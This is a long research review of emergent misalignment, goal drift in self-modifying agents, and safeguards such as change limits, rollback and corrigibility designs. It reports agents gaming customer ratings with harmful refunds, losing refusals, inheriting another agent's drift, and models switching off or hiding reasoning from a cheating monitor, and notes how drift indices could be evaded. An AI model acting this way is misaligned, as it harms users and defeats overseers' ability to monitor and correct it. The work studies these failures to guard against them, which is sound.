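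Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation. The results may be compatible, because the first depended heavily on models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the second study had 70 billion.

Limiting how much a model's outputs can change looks more promising than limiting the rank of its weight updates. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that penalising KL divergence from a reference model suppresses emergent misalignment. KL divergence was also the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*. But even a little further training without the penalty can bring the misalignment back, and the penalty makes it hard for the model to learn harmless tasks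 that differ from what it already does.

### New goals or a new character?

In these studies, "misaligned" usually means that another language model gave an answer a low score. These scores measure behaviour, and the behaviour was too inconsistent to establish a new goal, since GPT-4o still answered acceptably about 80 per cent of the time on questions chosen to show the effect. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed".

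The changes went beyond short answers. The insecure-code models behaved differently from the controls on Machiavelli, a benchmark that records how often a model breaks ethical norms when making decisions in social situations. They were also more willing to deceive. These results make it less likely that the training only taught the models to say shocking things, but they don't identify an outcome the models were trying to bring about.

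A change in the character the model plays would explain the broad effect without requiring a new goal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, thousands of examples in which the Assistant gives users unsafe code are evidence that the Assistant is malicious, and the model then plays that malicious character on other subjects.

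That explanation seems incomplete, because models that give harmful answers do not always describe themselves as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested six versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful data. They showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 per cent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

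The same difference appeared when the researchers showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial version picked it 99 per cent of the time, and the insecure-code version only 14 per cent. The insecure-code version picked its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time. If we judge a model's values by what it endorses, there is much stronger evidence that the financial version's values changed. But a model playing a villain would also describe itself as one, so the financial version's self-description can't settle whether it would pursue harmful ends when nobody asked about them.

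The insecure-code results may reflect a character that has become less stable rather than more evil. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds evidence that the training weakens features of the normal assistant as well as strengthening malicious ones. Reactivating some of the weakened features moved the misaligned models back towards normal behaviour. Such damage might also explain some of the "ethical drift" that Pope and colleagues reported after ten factual edits.

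The evidence on how hard it is to reverse a deep change of values is unreliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers in the data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

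On current evidence, narrow training can change the character a model displays across many subjects, and some datasets produce a character that openly endorses harm. None of these experiments shows a model steadily pursuing a new goal over a long task. The difference between displaying a character and pursuing a goal may matter less in practice if the character persists, since an assistant that acts as though it doesn't care about its users can hurt them without any plan. Anthropic's *persona selection model* lists as an open question whether longer and more intensive training could give a model goals of its own, beyond those of the character it plays. A test would have to give the model a reason to drop the character, such as a different role, and then check whether it still went out of its way to cause the same harm.

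## What happens to the goals of agents that already modify themselves?

Researchers chose the harmful training data in the experiments on emergent misalignment, but many current agents choose what they learn from. They set themselves exercises, save notes on past tasks, write their own tools and edit their own instructions. In most tests such agents became less cautious, sometimes after changes that each looked useful and involved nothing harmful. Others kept their stated values through many rewrites. Hardly any of these tests can distinguish an agent that has gained a new goal from one that has only lost its habit of refusing harmful requests.

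### Most routes bypass the weights

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) divides an agent into four parts that it can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the sequence of steps that turns a request into a result. Only changes to the model, made through self-training, alter its weights.

Editing the agent's standing instructions is a fifth route. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that reads a set of text files defining its identity. One of them, SOUL.md, contains its personality traits and safety boundaries. An agent with permission to edit such a file can change its behavior from the next session on. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists other agents that adapt without training, including Voyager, which builds a collection of reusable programs, and Gödel Agent, which rewrites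 its own control code.

Suppose the developers of the nightly assistant freeze its weights. It could still save a note that staff give high ratings when it approves their expenses quickly, write a script that skips a check, or delete a line from its instructions. None of these edits would count toward a limit on weight changes. They also wouldn't count toward a KL limit that compares the bare model's outputs on fixed prompts, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same text. To detect how these edits change its behavior, the developers would have to test the whole assistant with its notes, scripts and instructions in place.

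### Self-training on harmless data

Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after a self-training method called Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents programming exercises and solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. The model earns rewards for setting exercises it can learn from and for solving them correctly. The researchers report that safety declined even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

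The share of safe responses to HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell for all four models. The smallest drop was from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent, or 18 more unsafe responses, and the largest was from 64.8 to 57.0 per cent. The team also repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, as one would expect if small steps add up in one direction.

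The declines were much larger on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. The team also used this set to test two of the other routes. The rows involve different models, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| What changed | Did the weights change? | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training, 7-billion-weight coding model | Yes | 31.3% | 0.6% |
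| Self-training, 14-billion-weight coding model | Yes | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | No | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | No | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The self-trained models refused few of these requests to begin with. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), by contrast, started with models that refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-improvement, they refused about 70 to 75 per cent, with similar results in three model families. Most of the loss came in the first 200 steps, and the rate then levelled off. The paper predicts that longer training would do more damage, but the models may instead have settled at a new level.

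A lower refusal rate is weak evidence of a new goal. RedCode-Gen counts a response as a refusal only if the model writes no code, so answering a malicious request with useless code doesn't count as refusing. After hundreds of steps of answering every prompt with code, the model may only have lost its tendency to refuse.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks matched to its current abilities. On 140 test cases, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it opened an editor and started work. The agent's actions changed, not just its words, but this doesn't show that it now wants to frighten people. It may still have its old goal of completing the user's task, but no longer make an exception for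 harmful requests like this one.

### Memories, workflows and tools

The memory result in the table comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that Shao and colleagues ran on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights. It worked on 50 software problems in three rounds and condensed its attempts into written strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused malicious requests less often and carried out 20.6 per cent of them, up from 0.6 per cent. Telling the model to treat the memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. The baseline agent had no memory, so some of the effect may come from any long passage of coding advice in the prompt. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that agents with fixed models became less safe when they stored experience from harmless tasks.

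A single saved memory can change how an agent behaves. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. The saved experience added little text to the agent's memory, but it affected how the agent treated later customers.

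The team also wrote histories for 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models as memories. About 72 per cent of the time, on average, the models took an action that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, the figure doesn't measure how often agents would acquire such memories on their own.

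In the workflow experiment, behaviour changed while the model stayed the same. An automatic method spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming problems, starting from a single step in which the model wrote an answer. The best workflow it found had the model write three answers independently and then choose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although nothing about the new workflow looked dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step could favour the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one.

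Simple probability could explain most of this drop. If the model refuses on 36.3 per cent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the last step always selects an answer over a refusal, then the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. That happens about 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). This is only a rough check, because real attempts at the same request aren't fully independent, but it shows that an agent can refuse much less often even if the model's own tendency to refuse hasn't changed.

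To test tool-making, the team gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive, and reuse it on a second task where the archive might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks went wrong. The tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5 per cent of second tasks, and the agent used a sound tool unsafely in another 31 per cent. The test did not compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves, so these figures measure carelessness or lack of skill, not drift.

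*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of agents on the same office and household tasks. One agent in each pair could edit its instruction files, memory procedures or tools, and the other couldn't change itself. The study then stopped all editing and gave both agents new tasks that could be completed safely. The self-modifying agents generally completed more of these tasks, but also committed safety failures that their partners avoided. One agent had learned from feedback to give fuller answers, and later disclosed access information that the recipient didn't need.

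This pairing is good evidence that self-modification caused the failures. But the failure rates are not typical, because the team searched for sequences of ordinary tasks that would lead to a failure and kept safety tests that the unchanged agent passed. Unsafe behavior also doesn't always carry over to a new session. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cleared each agent's session but kept its library of saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe procedures, but only 15 caused harm in a new session.

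### Restoring the instructions but not the memory

If an agent's instructions have changed for the worse, one remedy is to restore the old ones. Some researchers prevent the change in the first place. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave no OpenClaw agent permission to edit its own SOUL.md, to avoid personality drift.

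Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring the instructions is enough. Tallam started with an agent whose self-description called for care, thoroughness and openness about uncertainty, then replaced that description with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then received messages from a user who wanted speed and confidence, and chose which exchanges to store in memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories.

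A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. The scores run from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| New description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| New description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
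| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The new description raised the decisive-style score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after Tallam restored the old one:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The agent retained 68 per cent of the measured shift. The share varied by trait. Thoroughness fell by 3.2 points and recovered only 0.2, so 94 per cent of that shift remained. Anyone who inspected only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

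The experiment is very small, with five tasks, one model writing the answers and one judging them. It also lacks an important control, an agent that kept the original description throughout and received the same messages. One of those messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. The control agent might have become just as decisive, which would mean that the user's requests caused the shift, not the period under the new description. Following a stored request may even be what the designers want. The result does show that protecting the instruction file doesn't prevent changes in behavior that come through the agent's memory.

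### When agents write their own values

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides the best evidence of stability. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In each round, the model drafted new instructions for itself, tested them in conversations, and either adopted them or signaled that it had finished. In some of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned purpose, while in others it was asked to make itself happier or better.

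All six models wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their instructions, and these values survived repeated rewriting. They remained in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended past 100 changes, although their wording kept changing. Values were stable in other runs partly because some models rewrote so little. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rounds, whereas GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11 per cent of its runs.

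This may be because the same trained model wrote every version, so it could keep restoring values it had learned in training, even if an earlier rewrite had weakened them. An agent that could also change its weights by training itself would lose that protection. The study measured the wording of the instructions, and an agent can become less honest while keeping the word "honesty" in its instructions.

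Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, read the agents' value statements and measured the results of their work. They gave Claude Opus 5 a short list of values and had it improve a program over 15 sessions. "Openness" values favoured bold changes, and "conservation" values favoured proven methods. In most runs, they restored the original list before every session, which in effect set the total limit on changes to that text at zero. In a follow-up on one programming-contest problem, they let the agent revise its values and keep the revisions, but still restored its safety rules each time. Each version had ten runs.

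| Initial values | Average score, values restored | Average score, values revisable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When the agents could revise their values, the gap between openness and conservation shrank from about 60,400 points to 20,400. Both scores moved towards that of an agent with no stated values, possibly because of the same influence from the model's training that may explain Stroganov's result. The value statements also grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the problem, so technical advice may have displaced the original values.

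Nobody approved these revisions one by one, and the agents' stated values changed. But the scores measure how well the programs performed, and agents with similar scores could still have had different goals. The researchers also didn't test whether the revised values affected the agents' work on other problems.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

An agent's record of its own past actions also influences what it does next. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in a simulated investment fund (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*). For example, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and investors urged it to reduce carbon emissions. Every stock served one aim at the expense of the other. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its instructions almost perfectly for over 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), but all four models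 drifted to some extent.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They calculated drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent that puts 60 per cent of its budget into the right stocks and 40 per cent into the wrong ones scores 0.4. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models scored zero throughout 30 rounds of pressure.

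The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 rounds. The instructions were still to maximise profit, but the agent in the record was doing something else. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the direct pressure, continued the drift and generally made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and ten more after it should have switched back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully from this within ten rounds.

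Many of the other models in that version identified the goal correctly and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions required using the whole budget. It could also be a failure to carry out a goal the model still had. In another test, a more explicit prompt made GPT-5 mini follow its goal consistently.

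A model's own record can also mislead it. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering switched to the new goal. Models also recovered better from inherited drift in a second simulation, where agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from an agent that had given in to pressure.

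The agents in these experiments didn't change their own weights or instructions, so the results don't show agents rewriting their goals. But the results do show a risk for agents that make such changes. If the nightly assistant's developers replace its drifted model with a sound one but keep its logs, the new model may continue the old one's behaviour.

### Which values give way

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested whether agents abandon some instructions more readily than others. Three models each worked through 12 programming requests under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as an instruction to save time by skipping a repeated security check. In some runs, the code contained comments in favour of the opposite value. These were casual at first, and in some cases later included warnings from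 lawyers or regulators.

GPT-5 mini at first skipped the check as instructed, but by the ninth request it was performing the check in every run. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini also abandoned an instruction to export raw user data when comments appealed to privacy, but they almost never drifted in the opposite direction. Grok Code Fast 1 did, exporting identifiable records despite an instruction to anonymise them.

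Whether GPT-5 mini's goal changed depends on what we call its goal. If the goal is the instruction, the model had completely abandoned it by the ninth request. If the goal is what the model consistently pursues across situations, it may have been returning to a preference for security it had all along. In that case, a limit that held the agent to its instructions would work against its more stable goal.

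### How close the tests come to measuring goals

The studies use very different stand-ins for a goal, and they also differ in how much the agent changed at a time.

| Study | Stand-in for the goal | What changed, and in what steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests and acting safely | Weights in small training steps; memories and tools one or a few at a time; workflow over 20 rounds |
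| Tallam | A careful or decisive style | One complete change of description, then individual memories |
| Stroganov | Values written in the instructions | Repeated rewrites, with no limit on size |
| Liang and colleagues | Stated values, and the performance of the resulting program | Revisions between sessions, with no limit on size |
| Menon and colleagues | The objective in the system prompt | A record of actions that grew round by round |
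| Saebo and colleagues | An instruction that favours one value over another | A growing record of work and comments |

The studies that best distinguish which of two goals an agent is pursuing involve the least self-modification. In the trading simulation, the profit and emissions goals require different purchases and the agent can make either, but it modifies only its record of past events. Shao and colleagues studied agents that altered themselves more substantially, but they measured refusal rates, which can't show what goal an agent is pursuing.

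Tests that judge each agent separately can also miss a small shift that many agents share. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found that, on the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 to 6.4 per cent of simulated characters changed their value position during conversations. The population's values as a whole still moved in a consistent direction.

A stronger experiment would let a trading agent rewrite its own notes and instructions over hundreds of rounds, with a cap on the size of each change in only some runs. Researchers could then give the agent's first and last versions the same choices between profit and emissions.

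## What must be added to a step limit, and what does stability cost?

A step limit prevents sudden changes, but it allows small harmful ones and lets small changes add up. Developers can add a limit on total change, a pull back toward the original goals, tests of the agent's values, and a way to restore earlier versions. Each guards against a different failure. But the more firmly these safeguards hold an agent's goals in place, the harder it is to correct a goal that was wrong from the start.

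### Four additions

A limit on total change from a fixed version stops small changes from adding up indefinitely, as long as nobody replaces that version. It restricts changes by size, whether they are good or bad. An assistant that learns a hundred new company policies may reach the limit, while one that has only learned to flatter managers may stay well within it. Developers could protect some parts more strictly than others, as REVIVE does with a matrix's strongest directions, but they would have to know which parts matter for the agent's goals.

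A restoring pull acts all the time, whereas a total limit has no effect until the agent reaches it. The pull counteracts a steady push, but only in the quantity the developers chose to measure, and choosing that quantity badly can backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from a malicious direction during training on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

Even if an agent's weights are frozen, its instructions can drift. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) proposes an inner loop that regularly shows the agent its original task description and makes it plan again when it nears the boundary of its goal. This should help an agent that has lost track of its task, but it would do less for one that reads the description correctly and follows a saved memory instead.

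Narrow training can have broad effects that a limit on the size of changes may miss. Testing an agent's values in unrelated situations can reveal these effects, but it isn't enough. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the harmful data with harmless data, training on good answers afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour. After each remedy, models could pass standard tests and still be broadly misaligned in contexts that resembled the original training data. Developers should therefore ask the same questions both in unrelated contexts and in ones that resemble the training data.

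Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, helps when every test has missed a problem, but it has to cover everything the agent can change. In the experiment where an agent stayed decisive after its old description was restored, Tallam suspects that the 50 memory items it had kept were the cause. Clearing those items as well makes the model's input identical to the original agent's, so the original behaviour must also return, apart from random variation.

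Weights are harder to restore by retraining, so developers need either a saved copy or a design that keeps new learning separate. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) reports exact recovery when learned behaviour is stored in a removable component and the original weights are unchanged. An unmerged LoRA update can be removed in the same way. Rollback also discards anything useful the agent has learned since the saved version, and it can't help if that version already had the problem.

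Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, distinguishes reverting an agent's internal state from repairing a half-finished task and from reversing outside effects such as payments. It describes rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers. If the nightly assistant has deleted the audit logs, restoring its weights and memory won't bring them back.

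### One night's update

Suppose the nightly assistant goes through such a procedure, with invented numbers. The developers measure KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts, with the assistant's notes and instructions in place. They allow a divergence of up to 0.005 a night and up to 0.5 from the version they first approved. As in the bell-curve example, a shift of d in the assistant's outputs gives a divergence of d²/2. Each night's training has shifted the outputs by 0.09 in the same direction, and tonight's update is the twelfth.

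1. The developers save the weights, memory, instructions and tools, along with a log of the assistant's outside actions.
2. They train a copy and leave the working assistant alone.
3. They compare the copy with yesterday's assistant. The divergence is 0.09²/2, or about 0.004.
4. They compare it with the approved version. The total shift is 12 × 0.09 = 1.08, so the divergence is 1.08²/2, or about 0.58.
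5. They ask questions whose accurate answers staff won't like, first about unrelated subjects and then in the form of expense claims, which made up most of the training data.

| Check | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from yesterday | 0.004 | At most 0.005 | Pass |
| Divergence from the approved version | 0.58 | At most 0.5 | Fail |
| Accurate answers, unrelated subjects | 97% | At least 95% | Pass |
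| Accurate answers, expense claims | 88% | At least 95% | Fail |

The developers discard the copy and keep using yesterday's assistant. That assistant only just passed, with a divergence of 0.49 from the approved version, so they should now check whether it has the same problem with expense claims.

If training had also included a restoring pull that removed a tenth of the accumulated shift each night, the shift would have levelled off at 0.9 and the divergence at about 0.41, so the assistant would never have reached the total limit. It might still have learned to flatter people about their expenses, which only the last test would have detected.

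If both value tests had passed, the drift might have been only a change in policies. The developers could then approve the new version as their baseline. Repeatedly resetting the baseline would leave only a step limit, so they should keep comparing each new baseline with the first version on the value tests.

### The Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a total limit of this kind for models that repeatedly improve their own work. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answers with its first ones and combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

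index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning score compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The distribution score measures how far recent embeddings, as a group, have moved from the original group. The structure score covers features such as length, lists and blocks of code, and the vocabulary score compares how often each word or word fragment appears. People labelled a small set of answers as drifted or not, and the team chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 to match those labels.

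Changes in structure and vocabulary can add at most 0.33 to the score, so they can't exceed the threshold on their own. That seems sensible, because changing the layout rarely changes the goal. But a dangerous reversal may also score low. For example, "You may delete the audit logs" and "You may not delete the audit logs" have almost the same words and structure, and their embeddings may be close too.

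The team tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks. In each cycle, the model answered, the system scored the answer, and a new prompt asked for a better one. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, although the paper describes a "constraint-preserving loss", a term that normally suggests training that adjusts weights to reduce some quantity. Here, the prompt lists any rules that the last answer broke, such as a ban on made-up facts, and the process stops if an answer satisfies none of the rules.

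| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average index | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications, and another 48 were overconfident answers. The index rose at first, then levelled off within about five cycles. Some of that rise must reflect improvement, because correcting a faulty program changes it.

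These results don't show that the safeguards kept drift low. The process stops when the index passes its threshold, which helps keep the averages below that threshold, and the team ran no comparison without monitoring. The paper also contradicts itself on basic figures. It reports both that 173 of the 189 tasks converged and that 72.5 per cent did not, and it gives the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18.

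Its mathematical guarantees depend on the index being right. They assume that drift in any cycle is at most a constant L times the change in quality. If L is below 1, drift in a simplified version of the model settles at Lμ/(1 − L), where μ is the average quality gain per cycle. With L = 0.5 and μ = 0.02, drift settles at 0.02. But the assumption excludes the most worrying case, an agent whose goals change while its scores stay the same.

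One of the bounds is also too optimistic. According to the paper, expected drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles if quality doesn't rise on average. But its formula adds up the size of every change in quality, whether a gain or a loss. A hundred changes of 0.02 add up to 2 even if half are losses, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of cycles.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a model designed to evade the index might succeed. They also note that if the first version is misaligned, the index measures drift from a misaligned starting point.

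### Should goals be allowed to change?

A limit on total change from the first version applies to corrections as well as drift. Suppose the approved assistant had always interpreted unclear expense rules in the company's favour, and fixing this required a shift of 1.2. The divergence would be 0.72, so the total limit would block the correction. If the developers overrode the limit but left the restoring pull in place, later training would gradually undo the fix.

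In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) argues against permanently fixing an advanced system's goals. Human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of today's values may not be consistent. A system might also work around any part it can't edit, or persuade someone else to change it. Goertzel instead proposes metagoals, goals about how a system's other goals should change.

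A goal-stability metagoal requires each change to be smaller than the last by a fixed factor. If the first change is 0.1 and each later one is at most 0.9 times the one before, all the changes together can't exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The step limit shrinks fast enough to limit the total change. But Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes slightly above zero, and the rule limits each change only relative to the one before it, so small changes that never stop could still add up.

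Moderated goal evolution limits how fast an agent's goals change, but not what they eventually become. In its simplest form, it is a step limit applied directly to goals. It suits someone who wants time to notice and discuss changes, but it doesn't preserve the original goals.

Goertzel also suggests switching between these rules depending on circumstances. A system whose goals remain badly unsatisfied would lean towards changing them, even at the risk of changing them too fast. For the nightly assistant, that could mean dropping its goal of answering accurately because staff keep complaining about the answers. The proofs are only sketches, and Goertzel lists seven ways the stability argument could fail, including a distance measure that ignores something important and a metagoal that loses its influence over time.

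### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel distinguishes three ways a system can have a goal. A stored goal is a sentence in a prompt or file, and deleting the sentence removes the goal. A stable goal is protected by constraints that stop the system from moving away from it through deliberate self-modification. A possessed goal is one that the system's own memory and reasoning would rebuild if someone deleted it, much as a person's honesty depends on habits and memories as well as stated principles.

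The essay describes a "gate" that checks deliberate changes and a repair process that rebuilds damaged goals. Without repair, goals gradually decay even if the gate is perfect, because forgetting and corruption never pass through it. Perfect repair is not enough without a gate, since one approved change can be large enough to destroy the goal along with everything that could rebuild it. Drift stays bounded if repair removes more of it between changes than the next round of change and damage adds.

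An agent can therefore safely make larger changes if it has more time to recover between them. Goertzel proposes measuring recovery time by copying an agent into a sandbox and deleting its goal or the memories that support it. The essay reports no results from such experiments.

The values that survived repeated rewriting in Stroganov's study may be an example of regrowth. But repair can preserve unwanted traits as effectively as good ones, and the decisive style in Tallam's experiment also persisted.

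A reader of Goertzel's essay raises the same problem. The repair process detects movement away from the current goal but can't distinguish damage from justified revision. It could therefore treat a correction to a deeply possessed goal as damage and restore the original goal.

### Building a goal that accepts updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* tries to remove an agent's reasons for resisting correction. In its main example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can press a button that disables such requests. If the designers require the agent to obey requests, it has a reason to detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to trigger requests on purpose.

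Hudson's construction has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that a detour to prevent updates is a waste of effort.
2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates.
3. Give the agent that estimate as its reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting.
4. Pay the reward when the agent chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and make this immediate reward the only thing the agent cares about.

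Suppose going directly to the target is worth 10, the detour to the button reduces this to 8, and an agent that accepts requests has a 90 per cent chance of being shut down on the direct route. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are as follows.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
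| Press the button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept | 8 | 8.5 |

The best choice is now to go directly to the target and accept shutdown. The agent still plans ahead, because the estimate includes future results, but it has already received its reward by the time a request arrives.

Hudson proves that this works for any original goal that doesn't include keeping the agent's goals the same. Until the first request, the agent achieves its original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. This performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Disabling the update system must also have some downside for the agent, or the agent would have no reason to avoid it. For complicated tasks, designers would have to train a model to make the estimates, and the estimates could be wrong.

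In a small simulated world, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs in two layouts. This was about as often as possible, since crossing a tile triggered a shutdown request only 90 per cent of the time. Agents with other kinds of training accepted shutdown less than 10 per cent of the time. Those that couldn't refuse pressed the button instead in 63 and 80 per cent of runs.

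Hudson also gave three language models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would stop them if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1 per cent, but it told the models to act as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so they may mostly have been following an instruction. A more informative result is that attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 per cent, even though the prompt still said that hiding it could help.

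The models with the transformed goal still cheated 92 per cent of the time, as instructed in the prompt. An agent that accepts correction can still pursue a bad goal until someone corrects it, and it may do serious damage before then.

### Willing to change, but unable to

An agent that doesn't resist correction may still fail to learn from it. Wang and colleagues argue that a safe self-modifying agent must remain "teachable", meaning that after any permitted series of changes, it can still learn from new human corrections and apply them to new cases. An agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections could lose this ability by gradually giving corrections less weight until they had almost no effect, while still doing its job well.

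The experimental evidence for this is slight. The team trained one small classifier with a fixed training budget and another with 2.4 times as much. Their ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The same corrective training then improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second. The paper reports this as an 11.8 per cent drop in improvement, but the improvements varied between runs by several times the difference between the two classifiers.

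The proposed test would still be worth adding to the nightly procedure. Developers would apply the same small correction to a copy of each new version and check whether it changed the copy's answers to related questions that weren't in the correction. If the effect shrank from month to month, they could stop before correction became impractical. Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving some capacity, such as part of a LoRA update, for corrective training only. They accept that this will reduce performance somewhat, and compare it to the braking distance a driver leaves.

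Like the Two-Gate rule, these checks work only if the agent can't rewrite them. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping them outside the agent, such as in an external approval system. That gives whoever controls the system great power over the agent's goals. Hudson warns that an agent that accepts updates could accept one that replaces a socially beneficial goal with a goal that serves private interests. If a single manager can authorise updates to the nightly assistant, that manager can also authorise the flattery the total limit was meant to prevent.
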